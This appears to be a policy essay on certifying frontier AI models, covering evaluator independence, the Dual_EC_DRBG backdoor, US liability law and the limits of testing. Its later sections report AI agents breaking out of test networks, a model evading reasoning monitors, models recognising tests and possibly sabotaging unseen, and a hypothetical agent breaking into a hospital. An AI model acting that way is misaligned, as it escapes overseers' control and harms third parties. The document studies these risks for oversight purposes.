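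AI evaluation is a small field in which many people know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reports that an Anthropic employee moved to METR, which worked on the investigation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

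In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes similar ties among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. People involved with the forum responded by citing its independence rules, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman argues in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that the rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also cannot remove an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will lead to losing future access.

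None of these ties is evidence that an evaluator has biased a result. Still, the gap on job offers seems easy to close, because evaluators could agree not to discuss jobs with a developer while testing its models. A long ban on hiring developers' former employees would have a bigger drawback, because it might leave a certifier with independent staff who do not understand the models.

### How a suspected backdoor became a standard

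A certifier that is independent of industry can still be influenced by other parts of its own government. In June 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating the random numbers used in cryptographic keys. The NSA had developed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA advises NIST on protecting information, but it also breaks codes to collect intelligence.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to calculate *s*Q and outputs most of the result as random bits. It then calculates *s*P to get its next secret number.

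Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. From one output, that person can work out *s*Q, because the generator leaves out only 16 bits and a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying by *d* then gives:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output, including keys. Nobody else could find *d* by studying the standard.

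Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this weakness publicly in August 2007. Emails NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers working on the standard had already asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor answered that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way outsiders could check.

NIST kept the generator on its list for another six years. FIPS 140 offered no protection, because laboratories checked whether a module implemented an approved method correctly, and a correctly implemented backdoor would pass. The generator's standard allowed vendors to generate their own points, but Steve Marquess, an OpenSSL developer, reported in 2013 that a validated module had to use the NSA's. The validation tests also missed a bug that made OpenSSL's version of the generator unusable.

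In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said that the NSA had worked to weaken cryptographic standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew the generator in 2014. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work at its request concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, called the agency's continued support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable".

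NIST now relies more on open competitions, in which cryptographers from around the world try to break one another's proposals. These have worked well. In 2022, for example, two academics used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, while NIST was still evaluating it.

### The NSA's threshold and CAISI's supervisors

The NSA has an even stronger position in AI model testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models reach it. Unlike Dual_EC_DRBG, the benchmark is classified, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA might also want early access to capable models for its own operations, which would give it an interest in the outcome.

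CAISI might have served as a counterweight, but its own independence is now in doubt. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

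In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report, sourced to two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that the president had established the Super Intelligence Force and would ensure continued American leadership.

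The report does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell if someone had, because the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations.

The FDA has faced open political interference, which the public record helped to correct. In December 2011, its commissioner concluded that the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step was safe for girls under 17 to buy without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to refuse. The commissioner published her disagreement, and more than a year later, in April 2013, a federal judge overturned the refusal as "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified". An AI certifier could adopt the same safeguard by requiring any superior who overrules its technical staff to do so in a signed, public document.

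The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors for the NSA's threshold. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared experts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

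The proposal does well at keeping assessors independent of developers, but less well at keeping them independent of the government. The Defense Department would designate the assessors and already funds much of their work. The NSA sponsors one of the centres on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor from that list could catch technical errors, but to check the NSA's judgement, it would need a different sponsor and the right to tell Congress when it disagreed.

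## Who is liable when a certified product causes harm

Even an independent certifier will sometimes approve a dangerous product. People it injures may then sue the government that certified it, its manufacturer, or the private firm that tested it. In the United States, the government usually escapes liability but the manufacturer usually does not, with one large exception for makers of high-risk medical devices.

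### When the government is immune

In July 1973, fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 that Varig, a Brazilian airline, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died from the smoke and gases. Varig and the passengers' families sued the US government. They argued that officials had been negligent in issuing the 707's type certificate in 1958, because the regulations required the bin for used towels to be able to contain a fire and it could not.

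Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for negligence by federal employees, if a private person would be liable in the same situation. But it excludes claims about a "discretionary function", even when the official abused the discretion. *Discretionary Function Exception*, a guide by the law firm Kreindler, explains that this exclusion applies only if the official had a choice, rather than a course of action prescribed by statute or regulation, and the choice was of a kind that can involve policy.

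In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the Varig case together with a case about an air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas, killing four people. The FAA had issued a supplemental type certificate for the plane's petrol-burning cabin heater, and the owner relied partly on that certificate when he bought the plane. A lower court found that the heater's fuel line did not comply with FAA rules and held the government liable.

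The justices unanimously rejected both sets of claims. They reasoned that the manufacturer has the duty to make an aircraft comply, while the FAA only polices compliance. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers and had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work, and the court did not want judges to second-guess how it balanced safety against limited resources. The ruling also protected individual inspectors, because the plaintiffs alleged only that the inspectors had failed to check particular items.

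*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited this immunity. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, was almost completely paralysed by polio after he took an oral vaccine in 1979. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data, and had later released a batch that did not meet the standards. An appeals court dismissed the case because it thought officials had as much discretion under the vaccine rules as under those in *Varig*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, again unanimously, because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

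The family still had to prove its allegations. Its case would have been harder if officials had received all the data and misjudged them, because the government could have argued that the judgement involved policy. But a federal appeals court applied the limit in 1993, when it upheld a ruling that the government was liable for releasing other batches of polio vaccine in breach of its own regulations.

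A certifier that writes many mandatory steps into its rules therefore gives victims more chances to sue, so a cautious agency may prefer vague rules. People who rely on an inaccurate certificate face a further obstacle, because the act excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In the Varig case, the appeals court avoided this exclusion by treating the claims as complaints about a negligent inspection.

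### When approval protects the manufacturer

In most states, complying with a government standard helps a manufacturer but does not ordinarily end the case. A jury may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and still decide that the company should have done more. Preemption is a much stronger defense, because if federal law displaces the claim, the injured person loses even if the company could easily have made a safer product.

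Three Supreme Court decisions and one from a federal appeals court in Philadelphia show how approval affects lawsuits over devices, drugs and aircraft parts.

| Case | Product and approval | What federal officials had reviewed | Could the maker improve it without prior approval? | State lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker lead, 510(k) | Similarity to an older device | Often | Allowed |
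| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Balloon catheter, PMA | Safety and effectiveness of this device and its label | No, if the change affected safety | Mostly blocked |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Anti-nausea drug | Safety, effectiveness and the wording of the label | Yes, by strengthening the warning | Allowed |
| *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) | Aircraft engine, type certificate | Compliance with minimum design standards | Sometimes | Allowed |

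Both device cases depended on a law that bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through 510(k). The court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 on an application for premarket approval (PMA). The FDA had not required Medtronic to use any particular design, so a jury that found the design unsafe would not contradict anything the agency had decided.

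Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, and its manufacturer, Medtronic, had to make it almost exactly as approved. A jury verdict requiring a safer design would have imposed a requirement different from the FDA's, so the Supreme Court blocked the claims. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke FDA rules, for example by making a device that does not match the approved design.

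Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected the drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which mentioned the danger but did not forbid the method. The drug's maker, Wyeth, argued that it could not satisfy both the FDA and the Vermont jury that had found the warning inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning before seeking approval. To block the claim, Wyeth needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

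David Sikkelee died when a Cessna crashed in 2005, and his widow sued, blaming the design of the engine's carburettor. The engine had a type certificate, but an appeals court held that such a certificate shows compliance with minimum standards and does not by itself displace state product liability law. When the case returned in 2018, the same court found that the engine's maker had not shown that the FAA would have refused a safer design.

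How firmly federal law had fixed a product's design or warning predicts these results better than how thoroughly officials reviewed the product. The FDA examines a new drug at least as closely as a PMA device, yet Levine won. Generic drugs are close to a natural experiment, because their makers must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it themselves. For that reason, the Supreme Court in 2011 blocked claims that generic drugs carried inadequate warnings. A patient could therefore sue over the warning on a brand-name drug but not over the identical warning on its generic version.

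Liability also depends on how Congress words the statute. The device law contains a preemption clause, while the law on prescription drugs has no equivalent. A thorough federal review of an AI model would therefore not automatically protect its developer from liability, though even a shallow review could if Congress provided for it.

### Penalties for misleading the certifier

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, but companies usually pay money instead. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about the 737 MAX. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of people killed in 737 MAX crashes. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after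 Boeing reached a later agreement with the government.

Patients harmed by a product can sue over its defects, but generally not over any deception that got it to market. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients with bone screws in their spines alleged that a consultant had deceived the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because punishing fraud on the FDA is the agency's responsibility.

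A vendor that knowingly misleads the government about FIPS 140 validation can also be liable under the False Claims Act, even if no data breach has occurred. It can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so the people most likely to know that a module is unvalidated have a reason to report it.

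Defence contractors must score themselves against 110 security requirements, one of which is to use FIPS-validated cryptography to protect sensitive information. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104. A consultant later told the company that its true score was −142, but the company took almost a year to correct it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the claim against it. An AI developer that sold an uncertified model to a federal agency as certified could face the same kind of claim.

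### The firm that certified the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. It sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified the company.

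In the EU, private firms called notified bodies assess medical devices before sale and check the makers' quality systems. PIP, a French maker of breast implants, paid TÜV Rheinland for this work. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone it put in its implants. TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim of the fraud.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what duties a notified body had. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, but that a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left the question of when a notified body must pay damages to each country's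 law.

Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. In France, however, the highest civil court overturned a judgment in 2018 that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in May 2021 a Paris appeal court upheld a finding of negligence against the company in a case brought by about 2,700 women. Part of the dispute concerned purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. Litigation over compensation has continued since.

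The same firm, with the same duties under EU law, therefore won in one country and lost in another. The EU has since filled one of the gaps by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

US courts can also hold a private tester liable to people who never paid it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher had told readers that it examined products before giving them the seal. A tester might also be liable under the "Good Samaritan" rule, which requires anyone who takes on a task to protect someone else to do it with reasonable care. The appeals court in the Varig case thought a private aircraft inspector would be liable under that rule.

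### What a certificate would do for an AI developer

The US government's current reviews give developers little legal protection. Preemption requires a federal law or a rule with legal force, but Executive Order 14409 only sets up a voluntary framework. OpenAI could tell a jury that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, but the jury could conclude little from that without knowing what the officials had checked.

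In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A public certificate could help a careful developer in such a case by showing which risks the developer had tested for and what standard it had met. The certificate could also help the plaintiff if the developer had ignored its conditions or changed the model without telling the certifier.

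Members of Congress have proposed very different rules on preemption. The FRONTIER Act, as summarized in July by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would have prohibited states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. By December, three major bills were under discussion, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

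Small differences in a statute's wording could decide many lawsuits. In Riegel, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state "requirement", even though no legislature or agency had written one. A federal law barring state "obligations" could likewise block lawsuits unless Congress explicitly preserved them.

### Should a certificate shield the developer?

A liability shield is a law that protects a company from some lawsuits if the company meets certain conditions. A 2025 version of California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence.

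Other bills require less. The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give developers conditional protection from liability in return for disclosing information about their models' training and specifications, VentureBeat (2025) reported. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage. It would protect a developer that had published the required safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The text from the Illinois General Assembly also lets a developer with a similar safety protocol qualify through an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Such a developer could qualify once the agreement was in place, before the agency had made any findings.

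The main argument for a liability shield is that it gives developers a reason to apply for certification. Certification is expensive and may reveal faults, so a voluntary scheme needs to offer something in return. A shield also makes liability costs more predictable and keeps juries from setting conflicting standards. In the Riegel case, the court said that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

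But if certification shielded developers from liability, victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes. Developers would also have less reason to do more than the standard requires, which is a serious problem when the standard may be out of date within months. The Institute for Law & AI wants laboratories to ask how to make their systems safe, rather than how to satisfy a checklist. It argues that strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Lawsuits can also reveal hazards that a regulator has missed, as the Supreme Court observed in the Levine case, noting that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

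From 1996, Michigan law barred people from suing the maker of an FDA-approved drug unless the company had lied to the FDA or bribed its officials. But in 2004, a federal appeals court relied on *Buckman* to rule that patients could not use the exception for fraud unless the federal government had itself found the fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. Michigan's legislature voted to repeal the law in 2023.

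A federal shield could avoid that problem. Congress has protected makers of small aircraft from most injury claims once an aircraft or part is 18 years old. A plaintiff can defeat that protection, without a prior agency finding, by proving that the manufacturer knowingly withheld required information from the FAA.

On balance, the case for complete immunity is weak while AI tests are still immature. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut, would still reward certification. It should apply only to the certified version and the risks that the certifier examined. For example, a certificate for resistance to misuse in biology should not help a developer whose model hacked a bank.

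### The SAFE AI Act and government testers

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft SAFE AI Act, released on 2 December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is almost the opposite of a liability shield. The bill would also have government evaluators test models before deployment, so a developer could pass the government's tests and still have to pay for what its model did.

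The rule responds to cases like the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic and Google. The victims were outsiders who had no contract with the developer and no chance to refuse the risk. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, usually without access to its records.

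Several proposals would make it easier to hold AI developers liable. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests a smaller change that would let plaintiffs put a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses.

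The government's own testers would probably be immune under the present framework, because officials choose which models to examine and how. A binding internal policy can remove that discretion, and with it the immunity. Officials might have skipped a mandatory step in the framework, but because the framework is secret, a victim would struggle to find out.

Mandatory federal testing would increase the government's exposure to lawsuits. If Congress required an agency to run a particular test before deployment, and officials let the model through without it, victims could rely on *Berkovitz* to sue the government. Decisions about how hard to test would still be protected in most cases. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers the negligence of federal employees but not that of independent contractors, so victims might have a better chance against a hired tester than against the agency that hired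 it.

### One break-in and three defendants

Suppose Congress has created a certificate for AI models. By law, a federal agency must receive the results of five tests, including one that checks whether a model stays within the limits on its access to computers. An accredited private laboratory runs the tests, and the agency certifies the model.

A delivery company then uses the model as an agent to rearrange its schedule. The agent needs information from a hospital, finds a flaw in the hospital's network and breaks in. It accidentally corrupts the pharmacy's records, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong dose. The patient's family and the hospital sue the agency, the developer and the laboratory.

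If the agency received all five results but examined only two closely, the case resembles *Varig* and the agency is probably immune. If it issued the certificate with only four results, the case resembles *Berkovitz*. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the fifth test would have revealed the danger and kept the model off the market.

Without a preemption clause or a liability shield, the developer would have to defend itself in court and could offer the certificate as evidence of its care. A preemption clause like the one for medical devices might block the claims, but only if the certifier had reviewed the relevant safeguards and the developer could not change them without permission. The developer would lose this protection if it had weakened those safeguards after certification. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the developer would probably be liable, since nobody intended the break-in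 and the hospital was a third party. If the developer had hidden an earlier break-in from the agency, it could also face criminal charges.

A laboratory that ran the prescribed tests competently would have a good defence, even if the tests were too easy. That defence would be much weaker if its staff had ignored logs showing the model trying to break out, because the EU's court said a notified body must follow up that kind of warning sign. The hospital may never have seen the certificate, so a claim based on reliance, like the one in *Hanberry*, would be difficult. A US court might still apply the Good Samaritan rule if the laboratory's carelessness had increased the danger.

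The outcome may depend on who can pay. A small developer could go bankrupt after one such accident, as PIP did, leaving the laboratory as the only defendant with money. The certifier could require both the developer and the laboratory to carry insurance before it accepts an application.

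## Where the comparison with general-purpose AI models fails

A certificate is useful to a court, an insurer or a hospital only if it is good evidence of how the product will behave. Certificates for aircraft, cryptographic modules and drugs usually are good evidence, because certification depends on conditions that these products meet and frontier models often do not.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The company usually tests more than it would on its own because the regulator wants more evidence. A company with other products in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

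Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works in medicine because regulators can identify each product and its maker, know roughly which harms to look for, can see that trials are taking place, and deal with a manageable number of companies. Frontier AI is a weak fit because the product is hard to define, nobody can list some of the harms, let alone estimate their probabilities, harm may spread far beyond the user, and many parties can alter a model after its developer has finished. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug reviewers work with, but they do not rule out approval for AI.

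The table separates six conditions and shows how well the older regimes meet them.

| Condition | FAA type certificate | FIPS 140 validation | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product and its use are defined | A design with operating limits | An exact version inside a boundary | A product for a stated use |
| The harms are known | Mostly, from past accidents | Mostly, from known attacks | Mostly, from past patients |
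| Tests predict behaviour in use | Well for structures, less well for pilots' reactions | Well for algorithms, but not for the buyer's whole system | Well for common effects, poorly for rare ones |
| The certifier can judge the evidence | Usually, with much delegation | Yes, mostly on paper | Yes, and staff can rerun the analyses |
| Withholding approval contains the risk | Yes, the aircraft carries no passengers | Only for federal buyers | Largely, since the company cannot sell the drug |
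| The harm avoided outweighs the delay | Usually, since airlines can fly older models | Doubtful when better cryptography is waiting | Critics strongly disagree |

Containing the risk and justifying the delay matter mainly when a certificate controls release. Even a voluntary certificate needs the other four.

### Defining the product and its use

The same general-purpose model may answer tax questions, write software and operate a web browser. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach suits applications better than base models, the general models on which other companies build. Reviewers can test whether an application does a particular job safely, but they cannot list a base model's possible harms in advance because they do not know all its uses. For base models, the institute suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks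 to a whole system. It also wants developers to document their base models and training data so that people evaluating the applications can use that information.

The institute adds that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits as well as its harms. Makers of general-purpose models rarely make specific claims that a reviewer could test, so a certifier usually has no stated benefit to weigh against the risks.

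The FDA has cleared Aidoc's radiology model for particular findings, which shows that reviewing individual applications can work. But reviewing only applications leaves a serious gap. If a base model can break into computer networks, every product built on it may inherit that ability, and each product's reviewer would have to discover the problem separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a fault in one widely used model can spread to all the applications that depend on it.

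The best reply is to define a base model's certificate by the harms tested instead of the intended use. A tester can check whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons without knowing whether the customer is a bank or a school. The bank could not use such a certificate to judge the model's tax advice. The certificate would also have to list the tools and safeguards the testers used.

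### Knowing which harms to look for

Carpenter and Ezell observe that the list of things that could go wrong with a new drug is usually manageable in practice, even though in theory it could be endless. Drug reviewers know to check the liver, for example, which processes many drugs, and they have established measures of liver damage.

For AI, they describe two separate difficulties: people can describe some harms but have no sound way to estimate their probability, and other harms may not have occurred to anyone. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red teams likewise tend to test what they have already imagined.

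For example, on 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They did not see how serious the evidence was.

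Certifiers can answer part of this objection by naming the harms they tested for. Developers and governments already test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and a certificate limited to those harms could be accurate and useful. It would mislead buyers who took it to mean that the model was safe in general.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester gives a model *n* independent tasks, and the model never fails. If its true chance of failure on each task is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is:

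(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

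The same reasoning works for hours of use. If failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, would therefore take:

*T* ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without a failure

Measuring an aircraft's failure rate through flight testing alone would take more than 340,000 years with a single aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from the aircraft's parts, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

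Drug trials cannot show that a failure rate is near one in a billion either. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, so the FDA has to watch for rare reactions after approval. A certificate can therefore be informative without proving that failures are extremely rare.

AI testers have an advantage because they can copy the product. A million copies of a model running at once would complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. That would be very expensive, but the number of hours is not the main obstacle.

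The larger problem is that the rule assumes independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 tasks by varying 20 basic scenarios. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the tester has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 15%, not 0.3%.

The trials must also resemble real use, and some users will be looking for failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of one set of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The previous score was 96.23%, so this is a large improvement. But if an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts with the same chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be:

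1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each failure and reuse whatever works.

Models can also behave differently in ordinary use than in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a certifier using those tests would have missed the difference.

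Developers acknowledge these limits. A week after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Claude Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned, however, that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. A certifier could treat the drop as evidence of improvement, but could not use the 30% figure as the rate at which customers would see such actions.

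Tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a test network in every run, testers can establish that it has this ability without a billion hours of testing.

Engineers may also be able to make a whole system safer than the model alone, as they do with backup instruments. If a model attempts a forbidden action in one task out of 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000, only one task in a million should lead to an unnoticed violation, again assuming the two failures are independent. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to evade them. A capable model might therefore make its own monitor fail, which a broken instrument cannot do to its backup, so the certifier would have to test the model and monitor together.

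### Models that recognise tests

Unlike drugs, AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Comparing a model's scores for a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation would correctly identify the test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

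A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models, but when asked, it distinguished simulations from real use better than either. The institute saw no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might sabotage such work extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

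Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of the same model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment and agreed with Anthropic that its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model. A certifier would also need to be free to give no verdict when its tests are inconclusive.

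Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way anyway, and so far the measured effects are small. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5, although its internal activity appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so the danger is possible in principle. The reassuring results are weakest for the rare, concealed behaviour that worries evaluators most.

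Certifiers have dealt before with products that behave differently during tests. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers had found the high emissions by measuring cars on the road. An AI certifier could likewise compare test results with records of real use, with protections for users' privacy. But investigators could look for the deceptive software that Volkswagen's engineers had written, whereas an AI model could behave differently during tests without anyone having written an instruction to do so.

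### Judging the evidence

Unlike the FDA's statisticians, AI evaluators often lack both the data and the methods to check a developer's results. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output, and that techniques for explaining how a model works internally rely on major simplifications. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose in training and how their internal tests turned out, but they keep much of this private.

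Unfavourable tests are also easier to hide in AI. A drug trial involves hospitals and outside professionals, and the FDA knows about it before it starts. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers and tell nobody. Outside testers depend on the developer for access, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug if it refuses to give the FDA its evidence.

Staffing matters too. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds or thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. Nothing similar existed for AI developers.

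These are good reasons to doubt a certificate issued now, but they apply less to one issued after several years of mandatory reporting. According to the AI Now Institute, much of today's knowledge about drugs exists because the FDA made companies produce it. The institute draws on the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI certifier could begin by requiring complete test records and access for its own staff, then use what it learned to develop better standards.

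### Harm before release and after publication

Denying approval protects the public only if the product is harmless while unapproved. A failed drug usually goes unused. But as Carpenter and Ezell point out, somebody could steal an unreleased AI model or develop a similar one. The developer may also be using the unreleased model internally, since leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues.

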